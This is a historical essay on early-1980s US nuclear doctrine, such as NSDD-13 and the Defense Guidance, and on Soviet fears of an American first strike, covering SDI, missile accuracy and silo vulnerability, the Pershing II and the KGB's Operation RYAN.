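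In October 1981 Reagan replaced Carter's PD-59 with NSDD-13, titled *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. The directive begins with the aim of deterring attack, then adds: "Should nuclear attack nonetheless occur, the United States and its Allies must prevail." Reagan wanted forces that could hold out in a nuclear war of indefinite duration, and he asked for "terms favorable to the United States," where Carter had asked for acceptable terms. William Odom, a colonel on Brzezinski's staff who drafted much of PD-59, later judged that NSDD-13 continued its general thrust with less understanding of what was needed, and that officials did "little or nothing of consequence" to put the change into effect.

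The directive required planners to prepare attacks on Soviet nuclear forces first, then on the political and military leadership, then on other military forces and industry. It also required that a president be able to hold back the attacks on the leadership and the wider economy for a long time. Soviet leaders would then still have a government and an economy to lose, which would give them "a strong incentive to seek conflict termination" before anyone attacked American cities. Prevailing in this sense meant having more left to threaten than the other side when the bargaining began. The directive does not mention occupying the Soviet Union or replacing its government.

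The Pentagon turned the policy into instructions for the armed services in its Defense Guidance for fiscal years 1984 to 1988, a secret 125-page plan. Fred Iklé, a nuclear theorist who was then undersecretary of defense, supervised the drafting. Richard Halloran, the New York Times reporter who broke the story of the plan, listed its six nuclear objectives in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008). The first was to deter the Soviets "by being convincingly capable of responding to a first strike." Others were to prevent Soviet coercion, support allies and limit damage to the United States. The plan imagined a long war because it also called for keeping weapons in reserve, so that the United States would never end a nuclear war disarmed while its enemy was still armed.

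Reagan endorsed this approach in NSDD-32, which set the goal of "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict." NSDD-75, his directive on relations with the Soviet Union, is closer to Carter's language. It states that Soviet leaders should always foresee "outcomes so unfavorable to the USSR" that they would have no incentive to attack.

### Leaks, shovels and speeches

Most of the people who argued about these documents had never seen them. Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state, first learned of PD-59 from the newspapers, because Brzezinski had excluded his department from the work. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, thinks officials almost certainly leaked PD-59 to the New York Times on purpose.

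Halloran's story on the Defense Guidance ran on May 30, 1982, under the headline "Pentagon Draws Up First Strategy for Fighting a Long Nuclear War." The word "first" overstated the strategy's novelty, since Odom had already imagined a war in which "days and weeks will pass" while American forces looked for targets worth a warhead. Television covered the story with film of nuclear tests. Weinberger invited Halloran to breakfast and politely complained that the headline made the United States seem to be plotting an offensive nuclear war, but some of his officials suggested that the coverage might help deter the Kremlin.

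In August Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times reported on NSDD-13 and the Pentagon's master plan for carrying it out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon A-plan reported, giving US edge on USSR* used stronger language. It described a plan to make the United States capable of "winning a nuclear war with the Soviet Union," and relayed the claim that this was the first time Washington had been reported as saying such a war could be won. It also mentioned $18 billion for a communications system that could endure a protracted nuclear war. The word "win" does not appear in NSDD-13, and the Monitor's summary left out the condition that the Soviets would have attacked first.

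Strategists outside the government could be blunter. *Victory Is Possible*, by Gray and Payne, argued that nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, could have "a wide range of possible outcomes." In Arms Control Wonk's *What’s the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, the arms-control specialist Michael Krepon quotes their main recommendation, that the United States "plan to defeat the Soviet Union" while limiting its own losses enough to recover. Krepon writes that this would have required both weapons that could promptly destroy what the Kremlin prized most and effective national missile defenses, which Reagan proposed in March 1983. *Victory Is Possible* is poor evidence of official policy in 1980, because Gray and Payne wrote it to complain that many senior officials thought nuclear war unsurvivable and that this view was ruining American defense planning.

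Thomas K. Jones, a senior engineering official in Weinberger's Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the country could recover from a nuclear exchange in two to four years. He said Americans would dig holes, cover them with doors and pile three feet of dirt on top, adding, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." Halloran says the remark did not reflect mainline thinking in the Pentagon. Still, civil defense, like missile defense, is relevant to a first strike because a government that expects its people to survive retaliation has less reason to fear it.

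Reagan's two best-known speeches on the Soviet Union contained no war plan. He gave the ash-heap speech nine days after Halloran's story appeared, and spoke of "the decay of the Soviet experiment" and of a "march of freedom and democracy" that would outlast Marxism-Leninism. In the evil empire speech, as Miles notes, he called for the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals, but the famous phrase overshadowed that call.

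### How the words read to an opponent

By the spring of 1983, a Soviet analyst could compare these texts. The president was forecasting the end of the Soviet system, the Pentagon meant to prevail in a long nuclear war, one of its officials thought the population could survive by digging shelters, and two well-known strategists wanted to plan for the Soviet Union's defeat. Nobody in Washington had combined these positions into a single policy, but an analyst whose job was to find the policy behind such statements had some reason to think there was one.

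Weinberger reasoned about the Soviet Union in much the same way. In a letter to thirty American and forty foreign publications on August 23, 1982, he listed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, their reloadable launchers, Soviet civil defense and Soviet military writings. "Whatever they claim their intentions to be," he concluded, the Soviets were arming as if they thought they could start and win a nuclear war. Anyone in Moscow who judged the United States by this method would have set aside American denials and looked at the accurate missiles on order, Jones's remarks about shovels, and the leaked Defense Guidance.

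In 1980 Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, warned Muskie that Washington might be giving Soviet military literature too much weight. Shulman had not read PD-59, but he said American military writing could "easily convince" the Soviets "that we have such options and such beliefs." He also worried that planning to hit command posts and leaders would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable. Research since the Cold War suggests he was right about the literature. According to studies cited by the National Security Archive, Soviet commanders had "no working definition of victory" and little confidence that their country would survive. The Soviet belief in victory that PD-59 was meant to correct was therefore probably weaker than its drafters supposed, and to outsiders the directive looked like a sign that American officials held the same belief.

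The word "prevail" made matters worse. Theodore Draper, a historian who answered Weinberger's letter in The New York Review of Books (1982), looked it up and found that it meant gaining ascendancy "through strength or superiority," which is what nations have always meant by winning. The full text of NSDD-13 set out a narrower idea, a war cut short by bargaining, but newspaper readers had the word without most of the explanation.

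*The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine from the same period, also allowed a calmer reading. It summarized the uses of superiority as freedom of diplomatic action in peacetime, acceptable outcomes in crises and, if need be, the ability "to wage and survive war at any level." The first two uses involve no fighting. They resemble the checkmate without war that Andropov had described to Mielke in July 1981, and a Soviet reader could reasonably have concluded that the Americans wanted a lead to apply pressure.

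In his public reply to the SDI announcement, Andropov charged that Reagan hoped to win a nuclear war, which suggests that by March 1983 he had adopted the harsher interpretation, or found it useful. Not every Soviet complaint about Reagan's language can be traced to these documents, though. Miles quotes Andropov on the president's "vulgar speeches" just before describing the ash-heap and evil empire addresses, but his footnote dates the remark to the 1981 meeting with Mielke, almost a year before the first of those addresses.

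### The reassurances and why they carried less weight

Before any of his directives leaked, Reagan had begun to deny that nuclear war was winnable. At a press conference in March 1982 he said that "everybody would be a loser." In April he declared, "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He may well have believed it, and Halloran calls his later pursuit of arms control undeniably sincere. But Weinberger signed the Defense Guidance that March, and Reagan signed NSDD-32 within weeks of the April statement. When the leak came, the public learned of the Pentagon's plan soon after hearing the president's assurance, and the government funded the plan.

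Weinberger argued in his letter that if American forces could not survive a Soviet attack, a president would have to choose between firing them before they were destroyed and surrendering. Forces that could endure would let him wait. A country that can wait has less reason to shoot first, so spending on endurance is on its face better evidence that a government expects to be attacked than that it plans to attack. An attacker would also want a protected reserve, to deter retaliation for its first strike, but it would put a higher priority on weapons that could destroy the enemy's missiles.

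The letter is weaker where it denies the policy itself. Weinberger wrote that his modernization program did not mean "that we endorse the concept of protracted nuclear war," though three months earlier Reagan had committed the government to having the capability to fight one. Draper pointed out that the letter never mentioned the leaked documents, even though nobody had disputed the passages quoted from them. He called Weinberger's account of deterrence a hoax. In interviews that August, Weinberger said that a defense secretary "who's planning not to prevail" ought to be impeached. When Halloran asked how prevailing differed from winning, he replied, "We certainly are planning not to be defeated." Draper thought it absurd to claim that a country could lose a nuclear war but never win one.

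Weinberger could have answered that both sides might lose a nuclear war while one remained strong enough to set the terms for ending it, which is roughly what NSDD-13 describes. That would have been more accurate than his denial, but it would also have sounded much like a claim that a nuclear war could be won.

General David Jones, who retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that summer, undercut him by saying that preparing for a protracted nuclear war could become a "bottomless pit" and that he saw little chance of keeping any exchange from escalating. His criticism showed that the professional military was divided, but it also confirmed that a plan for such a war existed. Allied governments were not much reassured. One writer on European opinion in The New York Review of Books found that Weinberger's efforts had done nothing "to allay anxiety or to reduce bewilderment." Time (1982)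 observed that talk of winnable war had drawn new American voters to the nuclear freeze instead of rallying them behind stronger defense.

When Weinberger and Draper (1983) resumed their argument the following year, the secretary instead said that there could be no winners and that a nuclear war would be an absolute catastrophe. He told Draper to read the annual reports of the previous five defense secretaries, which would show that his policy was in the mainstream. Halloran, looking back in 2008, largely agreed with him. But this was poor reassurance for Moscow, because it meant that planning to fight a nuclear war was an established American practice that would outlast Reagan.

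The denials were also unlikely to persuade a suspicious government. Weinberger wrote his letter for newspaper readers during a campaign against his weapons programs, so he had a clear motive to sound peaceful. The Defense Guidance was a secret document that told American officers what to prepare for, and the Pentagon had little reason to mislead them. A Soviet official who had to choose between the two would naturally trust the Guidance.

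Some of the uncertainty about American intentions was deliberate. In NSDD-13, Reagan sought to make Soviet estimates of how a war would go "so uncertain and dangerous" that Moscow would never start one. He also wanted Soviet planners to face "strong uncertainty" about whether the United States would launch its missiles on warning of an attack. In principle, a rival can be unsure how a country would retaliate and still trust it not to strike first, but officials who encouraged doubt about retaliation could hardly expect that trust to be complete in practice.

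### Whether any text stated an intent to strike first

None of the American texts announces a plan or a willingness to launch a surprise attack. In his first directive on national strategy, PD-18 of 1977, Carter had rejected a "disarming first strike" capability. NSDD-13 contains no such rejection, but its demand to prevail applies if a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies "nonetheless" occurs, and the Defense Guidance likewise covers what to do after a Soviet attack. The sentence Krepon quotes from Gray and Payne has no such condition, but it is about how to fight a war and gives no reason to start one. Even Draper did not accuse Weinberger of wanting a nuclear war, and wrote that he "would be crazy to want one." Just Security calls some of Reagan's directives "offensively oriented," which fits the forces they required better than their scenarios for war.

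The texts do allow for first use, meaning the first use of nuclear weapons in a war that began with conventional ones. NATO had long reserved that option against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and Time's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* called it "self-avowed." Carter wanted nuclear forces to help deter non-nuclear attacks too. Reagan's directive, NSDD-13, includes quick nuclear strikes on "ground formations that emerge" during a campaign. First use against an invading army is very different from a surprise attack on Soviet missile silos. But NSDD-13 put Soviet nuclear forces first on its target list, and a general in Moscow might doubt that the Americans, once they had used nuclear weapons, would limit their strikes to the invading army.

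Viktor Surikov, who spent more than thirty years building and analyzing Soviet missiles, insisted in a 1993 interview for the Pentagon that the American strategy for a crisis had been to fire first and so limit the harm to the United States. He told his interviewer, John Hines, that if Hines denied this, he was either ignorant of his own country's posture or lying. Surikov based his claim on American studies which found that the United States would suffer far less damage if it destroyed Soviet missiles before they were launched. Hines acknowledged that Americans had done such studies, but they don't show that the United States had adopted the strategy. Surikov thought the Soviet posture was also pre-emptive, so he may have been attributing Soviet reasoning to the Americans. He argued from calculations about weapons and did not cite anything Reagan or Weinberger had said. The National Security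 Archive has published the interview.

In a 1983 letter to The New York Review of Books, a reader made a similar argument from Weinberger's own words. Weinberger had justified modernizing American missiles partly on the ground that the Soviets were hardening their silos to deny the United States the ability to retaliate. The reader argued that if the Soviets had fired first, those silos would already be empty, and a country that wanted only to retaliate would not need to hit them. This goes too far, because the Soviets might hold some missiles back, and Weinberger claimed they could reload their launchers. Still, an accurate missile destroys more if it strikes before the silos are emptied, regardless of what its owner has promised.

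## How missile defense and new missiles made a first strike look possible

In the 1980s Soviet officials argued that the United States was acquiring the weapons to launch a first strike and suffer little retaliation. Accurate new missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, Pershing IIs fired from West Germany would kill the people who could order the rest to launch, and missile defenses would shoot down any that the Soviets still managed to launch. A Soviet planner could reach this conclusion from the weapons alone, regardless of what American officials meant by "prevail."

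### Andropov's objection to a shield

On March 27, 1983, *Pravda* printed Andropov's reply to the SDI announcement. *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD*, an appendix to a 1985 congressional study of ballistic missile defense, reproduces part of the reply. Andropov said the United States would keep upgrading its offensive forces "at full tilt" until it had a first-strike capability. If it could also destroy Soviet missiles in flight, he argued, the Soviet Union could not retaliate, so he called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union."

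Andropov also cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which both governments had agreed to build almost no missile defenses. Under the treaty, each side could limit its offensive weapons without worrying that the other would soon be able to block the ones it kept. He warned that without this restraint both sides would race to build offensive and defensive weapons.

Hartman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called Andropov's tone the sharpest from the top Soviet leader in some time. He thought Andropov was still irritated by Reagan's "evil empire" speech and perhaps defensive about the SS-20s, about which he had accused Reagan of a "deliberate untruth." Hartman also noted that Andropov had not repeated the charge by TASS, the Soviet news agency, that the program would violate the ABM Treaty.

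Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, conceded that defenses paired with offensive systems could be seen as "fostering an aggressive policy," and added only that no one wanted that. Yet he was asking for both. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the address concerned rearmament rather than missile defense, and Time reported that he would soon give another speech on the need for the MX missile. Andropov's worry was shared outside Moscow. Time warned that the balance could become dangerously unstable if either side came close to deploying a shield first, especially before both had cut their offensive weapons.

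### How accuracy threatened the silos

Most of the Soviet warheads that could reach the United States sat on intercontinental missiles in underground silos, and an attacker had to land a warhead close enough to each silo to crush it. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads fall. If the blast can destroy a silo up to a distance r away, the chance that one warhead destroys it is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²).

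Suppose a warhead must land within 300 meters of a silo to destroy it. If its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of such warheads land, is 300 meters, one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo and two have a 75 percent chance. If the CEP falls to 150 meters, one warhead has a 94 percent chance and two are almost certain to succeed, provided they work. Halving the CEP improves the odds as much as multiplying the explosive power by eight. The MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, would be far more accurate than most of the missiles it joined, and the Trident D-5 would be the first submarine missile accurate enough to destroy hardened silos.

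Soviet silos were weaker than the Americans believed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the Soviet missile force from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee adviser who later remembered 1983 as a "pre-wartime period." In 1979 about 40 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. The strongest could withstand 1,500, but American analysts estimated 5,000 and sometimes more than 15,000. The Soviet Union could expect about 300 of its 1,398 land-based missiles to survive an American first strike, while American intelligence had estimated about 650. Podvig adds that the number of surviving missiles would have kept falling as the United States introduced more accurate missiles.

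More than 200 of those 300 missiles carried several warheads each, so upwards of a thousand warheads would probably have survived. The attacker would also have needed about 2,200 warheads to aim one at each of the 580 weakest silos and two at each of the others. That was roughly as many as the entire American land-based force had in the mid-1970s. The Trident D-5 mattered because it would add submarine warheads that could also destroy silos.

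The same calculation about their own silos had alarmed American officials. A 1978 intelligence estimate projected that by 1988 only about 17 of 1,000 American silos would survive a Soviet strike with two warheads per silo. The analysts had assumed that new Soviet missiles had a CEP of 220 to 280 meters, but Soviet flight tests showed about 400 meters. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force in 1991 barely had the ability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. The Soviet worry about vulnerable silos was better founded than the American one, because the Soviets knew how weak their own silos were.

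### Whether Pershing II could reach Moscow

NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs, each with one warhead, which was too few to disarm a country with almost 1,400 missile silos. The missiles alarmed Soviet officials because they were accurate and could arrive in roughly ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile from North America. A few aimed at command posts might have prevented anyone from ordering retaliation. According to the PFIAB report, reprinted by the State Department, Gordievsky described the leaders' worry about such a "decapitating" strike. Miles records that Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defenses, compared the new weapons to a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple."

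Washington gave the Pershing II's range as about 1,800 kilometers, while Soviet officials put it at 2,500. The American bases were in southwestern West Germany, slightly more than 2,000 kilometers from Moscow. By the American figure, a missile fired from its base could have hit command posts in the western Soviet Union but not Moscow. The launchers were mobile, though, and Moscow is only about 1,700 kilometers from the northeastern corner of West Germany, near Lübeck. A crew could in principle have hit the capital from there, but it would have had to set up a nuclear missile within a few miles of the East German border.

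Soviet planners could not verify the American figure for the Pershing II's range, and the missile would fly farther with a lighter warhead. They therefore had reason to plan for a longer range, and they did. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, notes that the Soviet Union made a great effort to ensure that Moscow's missile defenses could detect and intercept Pershing IIs. That effort is better evidence of concern than speeches are, though it shows only that planners thought the danger worth guarding against.

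### The arithmetic of a weakened retaliation

The number of Soviet warheads that would get through after an American first strike is

surviving warheads = N(1 − k)(1 − d),

where N is the number of warheads before the attack, k is the share destroyed on the ground, and d is the share of the remainder that a missile defense intercepts. Podvig's counts of Soviet missiles for 1983 and 1984, multiplied by the warheads each type carried, give about 6,400 warheads on land-based missiles. In the table below N is 6,400, and all the values of k and d are illustrative. A k of 0.6 is close to what Podvig's 1979 figures imply for missiles with several warheads.

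| Case | k | d | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield only, no first strike | 0 | 0.5 | 3,200 |
| First strike, older missiles, no shield | 0.6 | 0 | 2,560 |
| First strike, accurate missiles, no shield | 0.9 | 0 | 640 |
| The same strike with a mediocre shield | 0.9 | 0.5 | 320 |
| The same strike with a very good shield | 0.9 | 0.9 | 64 |
| A Soviet planner's worst case | 0.95 | 0.9 | 32 |

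A shield that stopped half of a full Soviet attack would let 3,200 warheads through and save almost nothing. After a successful first strike, only 640 warheads would reach the same shield.

The formula probably understates the effect, because a real defense has a limited number of shots. Suppose a shield can intercept 500 warheads. It would stop 8 percent of a full attack of 6,400, but 78 percent of the 640 that survive an accurate first strike, letting 140 through. The shield's value to its owner therefore depends heavily on who fires first.

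American analysts reasoned about Soviet missile defenses much as Andropov reasoned about American ones. Podvig quotes a March 1984 National Intelligence Estimate in which they judged that the Soviets would have little confidence in their defenses against a large-scale American attack, but would see considerable value in them against a retaliatory strike that had already been "degraded."

The calculation does not make an attack attractive. Most of the 32 warheads in the last row would each have about thirty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and no president could have known in advance that k would be 0.95. A cautious attacker has to plan for the second row, in which more than 2,500 warheads come back, while a cautious defender has to plan for the last. So Soviet planners could be seriously worried while Americans saw no first-strike option at all, and both would be using prudent numbers.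 This may best explain why each side found the other's view so hard to believe.

### Launch under attack, submarines, mobile missiles and decoys

The formula assumes that Soviet missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. Launch on warning means firing them as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. Podvig thinks geography ruled this out for the Soviet Union and that the realistic option was launch under attack, which means firing while nuclear warheads are exploding nearby. If half the force were launched this way and the attack destroyed 90 percent of the rest, 3,520 warheads would survive instead of 640. A shield that stopped half of them would still let 1,760 through.

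The Pershing II and the vulnerable command system mattered so much because launching under attack requires someone alive to give the order and equipment that still works. In 1983 the Soviets had reason to doubt both. Their warning satellites had entered full service only in 1982 and produced the false alarm of September 1983. The large new radars at Pechora and Gabala did not become operational until 1984 and 1985. Underground tests in the late 1970s had shown that the electronics in Soviet missiles were vulnerable to radiation, and engineers did not finish most of the redesign until 1985 or 1986. Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders during a nuclear attack, entered service in 1985.

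Submarines at sea helped because an attacker could not target them without finding them. With 200 warheads at sea, another illustrative number, 840 warheads would survive an accurate first strike instead of 640. But the Soviet navy kept only a small part of its missile submarines on patrol, and American submarines tried to follow them. Submarines in port were as easy to destroy as missiles in weak silos.

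The Soviet Union had no mobile intercontinental missiles in service in 1983. It had planned to field about 260 of an early type, the Temp-2S, by 1985, but it found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to eliminate it during arms negotiations. The Topol, which is carried by road on a large truck, first flew in 1983 and entered service two years later. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had 288 Topols and 33 missiles on railway cars by 1990, with about 600 warheads between them. An attacker that destroyed every silo would still have had to search a very large country for these mobile missiles.

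Decoys would let more warheads through the shield. Suppose each of the 640 surviving warheads travels with ten decoys and the defense cannot tell them apart. The shield's 500 shots are then spread over 7,040 objects, and almost 600 real warheads get through instead of 140. Decoys are also lighter and cheaper than interceptors and space-based lasers. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Institute of Space Research, told an American magazine in April 1984 that foiling such a system would always cost less than building it.

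### None of it was ready in 1983

| System | Position at the end of 1983 | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | First battery of nine missiles | December 1983 |
| MX | In flight testing | December 1986 |
| Trident D-5 | In development | 1990 |
| SDI | A speech and some studies | Never |
| Soviet Topol mobile missile | In flight testing | 1985 |
| Soviet Perimeter command system | In development | 1985 |

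The United States deployed only the first few Pershing IIs, and none of the other weapons in the Soviet argument, during 1983. Reagan said in the March speech that missile defense would take years, probably decades, and might not be finished before the end of the century. He did not formally establish the program until January 1984. By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on it, according to the Center for History and New Media, without producing a working system.

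Two of the main Soviet countermeasures, Topol and Perimeter, also arrived before the MX and the D-5. Any period when a first strike might have looked feasible was shorter than either side's planners feared. A Soviet leader could not have known this in 1983, but he knew that the accurate missiles and the shield were years away. On this evidence, he had good reason to dread the end of the decade but much less reason to expect a surprise attack that November. Matlock reached much the same view in his January 1984 memorandum.

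### What Soviet experts made of SDI

Soviet officials kept making Andropov's argument after his death, both in public and in private. In December 1984 his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, publicly described large-scale missile defense as a way to commit nuclear aggression without punishment. On January 7, 1985, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko privately told Shultz in Geneva that a defensive system would let the United States inflict a first strike "with impunity," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He called this "clear almost to the point of being primitive." Shultz (1985), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Shultz to the Department of State*, told Reagan that Gromyko had read out large parts of his presentation as agreed Politburo positions.

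Shultz replied that SDI was a research program that might lead to a more stable relationship built on defenses. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted him as saying that no decision to go further could be made for several years. A week after the meeting, Gromyko told Soviet television viewers why he was not reassured. The Americans had told him they had no intention of attacking, he said, which meant that the Soviet Union had to rely on Washington's conscience. He said he had asked them whether such a promise would be enough for them if they traded places, and he described their answer as "Silence." He was performing for his viewers, but the question was fair, since Weinberger had refused to accept Soviet assurances on the same ground.

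Podvig found much less alarm behind the scenes in his study of the Soviet response to SDI, which also drew mainly on Kataev's papers. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons programs, met about twenty times in the third quarter of 1983, and its agenda shows that none of the meetings dealt with anything connected to Reagan's announcement. Podvig thought that neither the political leaders nor the military yet appreciated the scale of the program, which is understandable because it barely existed at the time.

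The Soviet Union had already tried to shoot down warheads with lasers in a large 1970s project called Terra-3, which it canceled in 1978 when the lasers proved inadequate. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a group under Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to assess laser and particle-beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

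The Soviet argument against the shield applied even if the shield was far off and leaky. According to an American record of the November 1985 Geneva summit, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Gorbachev told Reagan that scientists believed any shield could be pierced, "So why create it." He reasoned that it made sense only against a retaliatory strike, when few missiles would be coming. An imperfect defense therefore looked more sinister to Moscow than a perfect one would have. Velikhov saw a further danger if both countries had shields, since each might then hope to gain by striking first.

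Gorbachev did not consider that SDI might be imperfect because Reagan was too optimistic about what engineers could do. Podvig found that Soviet arms designers were also optimistic when it suited them. They used SDI to argue for projects they already wanted, and in July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large programs of missile defense and space weapons, made up mostly of projects that predated Reagan's speech. The stated aim was to have a technical base by 1995 in case deployment became necessary, which suggests that the government did not expect an attack soon.

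By 1987 the military had settled on cheaper countermeasures, such as engines with shorter burn times, penetration aids to confuse the defenses, and weapons to destroy American satellites. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so the defense would have to track many targets soon after launch. The Soviet Union never put most of these countermeasures into service. Podvig thinks they mattered because they gave the leadership enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and sign the 1987 treaty that eliminated the Pershing II and the SS-20. He concludes that SDI mainly delayed arms control and strengthened Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation.

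A few of the projects continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Engineers tested a gliding warhead, designed to evade missile defenses, in 1990 and 2004. *Red Glare* (Long 2018) traces the strange new nuclear weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 partly to the Soviet experience of the Second World War. The memory of 1941 may therefore still affect how Russia prepares for an American attack.

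### Soviet doubts about their own retaliatory force

Podvig's evidence about what the Soviet Union built in the 1970s suggests that its government was preoccupied with surviving an attack. It tested warheads and electronics against radiation, designed missiles to be launched two and a half to three minutes after an attack on their silos, and kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated failures. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have been far better at destroying American silos. Podvig concludes that the Soviets wanted a force that could retaliate and had neither a plan nor the capability to fight and win a nuclear war.

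A government may build survivable weapons to preserve a deterrent it trusts, or because it fears that deterrence is failing. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long favor the second explanation in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), where MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. They argue that Soviet leaders never regarded their ability to retaliate as permanently secure, and worried that American advances in accuracy, submarine hunting and attacks on command systems might take it away. In other work they have shown that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than outsiders knew.

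This helps explain a puzzle Green had raised about the 1970s. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, the usual theory holds that large nuclear arsenals make further competition pointless, yet both superpowers, especially the United States, kept competing. Their behavior makes more sense if neither trusted the stalemate to last. The argument gets some support from former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They recalled that the American missile fields had convinced their high command, long before Reagan took office, that the missiles were first-strike weapons.

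The same interviews are a reason not to take Green and Long's argument too far. They describe a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Officers who accepted this finding had some reason to think that an American president would reach the same conclusion about an American first strike. Podvig's figure of 300 surviving missiles is another reason for caution. Soviet leaders could doubt that enough of their force would survive an attack in 1990 without thinking that Washington could safely attack in 1983.

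Soviet worry about the longer term had some basis. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in the arms talks of the 1980s, the United States used the idea of strategic stability, roughly a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, to tip the nuclear balance in its favor. In this account, the 1991 treaty embodied the American idea of stability and laid the groundwork for arms control under American military primacy.

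No one could tell from the arithmetic what an American president would do with such a lead. In a televised speech in June 1985, Gorbachev accused the Americans of hoping to achieve superiority over the socialist countries and dictate their will to them, and also of wanting to guarantee themselves an "unpunished nuclear strike." These were different accusations, because a country that could get away with an attack might get what it wanted by threatening one.

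## Operation RYAN and the search for signs of attack

In 1981 Andropov ordered the KGB to search for signs that the United States was preparing to strike first. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Soviet planners could count American missiles but could not learn from the count whether a president would fire first, and the KGB hoped its spies could find out. Pershing II missiles were about to arrive and Soviet warning satellites were still unreliable, so a few days' notice from a spy would have been more useful than a few minutes' notice from a radar.

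An agent close to the president would have been the best source. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains translations of East German files on the project, and Fischer infers from them that neither the KGB nor the Stasi had such an agent. Their officers had to watch from outside for changes in the routines of governments, armies, hospitals and banks.

### Three starting dates

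In 1979 a research institute under the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, began to study how spies might get early warning of a Western first strike. This was before Reagan took office in 1981, so his speeches did not start the project. Andropov first gave the KGB its general order in a secret speech on March 25, 1981, two months before the May speech that Brezhnev attended.

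Gordievsky, in a book with the historian Christopher Andrew, dated RYAN's launch to the May speech and described it as a joint effort by the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. But in the text the National Security Archive published, Andropov did not use the name RYAN or mention working with the GRU. According to the East German files, the May conference covered many kinds of "surprises", including terrorism, economic trouble and low morale at home. A secret CIA history called the KGB's assessment "more of a storm warning than a hurricane alert," although its author also reported that Politburo forecasters thought nuclear war more likely than at any time in the Cold War.

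In May 1982 the heads of the Soviet bloc's foreign intelligence services met in Moscow and drew up recommendations for cooperating on early warning. Miles thinks this meeting may have been RYAN's official start. On February 17, 1983, KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to stations abroad. The London copy went to the station chief, Arkadi Guk, under his alias, and Gordievsky carried it out of the embassy in his pocket, according to CrimeReads. Gordievsky and Andrew published the first page in Russian and the rest only in English translation, but papers from several East European archives support the document's contents.

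The KGB had an order in 1981, a plan to involve its allies in 1982 and tasks for its stations in 1983. Much of the dispute over when RYAN began is about which of these to call RYAN.

### How reports were meant to reach Moscow

The February 1983 instructions listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Headquarters wanted some answers by June or September, including where Western leaders would shelter in a war and how much blood the blood banks held. Stations also had to watch the government offices and counterintelligence services that would be busy before a nuclear war, and report on them at least every two weeks.

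Headquarters explained that early warning would lengthen the "period of anticipation" the Soviet Union needed for "retaliatory measures." The National Security Archive and Fischer both take this to mean a pre-emptive strike. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, called RYAN the largest intelligence operation in Soviet history and said its purpose was to detect an American attack and pre-empt it. That reading is possible, but a government with several days' warning could also send more submarines to sea, move its leaders to safety and prepare its missile crews to launch under attack. The phrase therefore does not prove that the General Staff planned to fire first.

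*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes the reporting system more clearly. In it, Markus Wolf, the head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, recorded talks in East Berlin that August with Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the First Chief Directorate. Selected officers abroad would report every month, and immediately if something looked urgent. Their reports would go straight to Kryuchkov, the head of the directorate, with a copy to the unit that supervised the officer. A new division at headquarters would keep two people on duty around the clock to follow incoming signs. It would also serve a special commission under Viktor Chebrikov, by then chairman of the KGB.

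Headquarters planned to give the officers one or two tasks in each of five areas (politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy) rather than the full list of signs. This was partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate reports, since the KGB evidently foresaw that officers with the full list might simply repeat it back.

### Parking lots, blood drives and archives

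The signs are known mainly from the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that survives in a Stasi copy. In the examples Miles gives from it, spies in Washington were to notice when secretaries arrived at work, whether the parking lots were unusually full, whether several former presidents had come to town, and whether officials all left a dinner or a ball at once. Elsewhere they were to look for extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, troops receiving protective suits, and Western embassies destroying documents in bulk.

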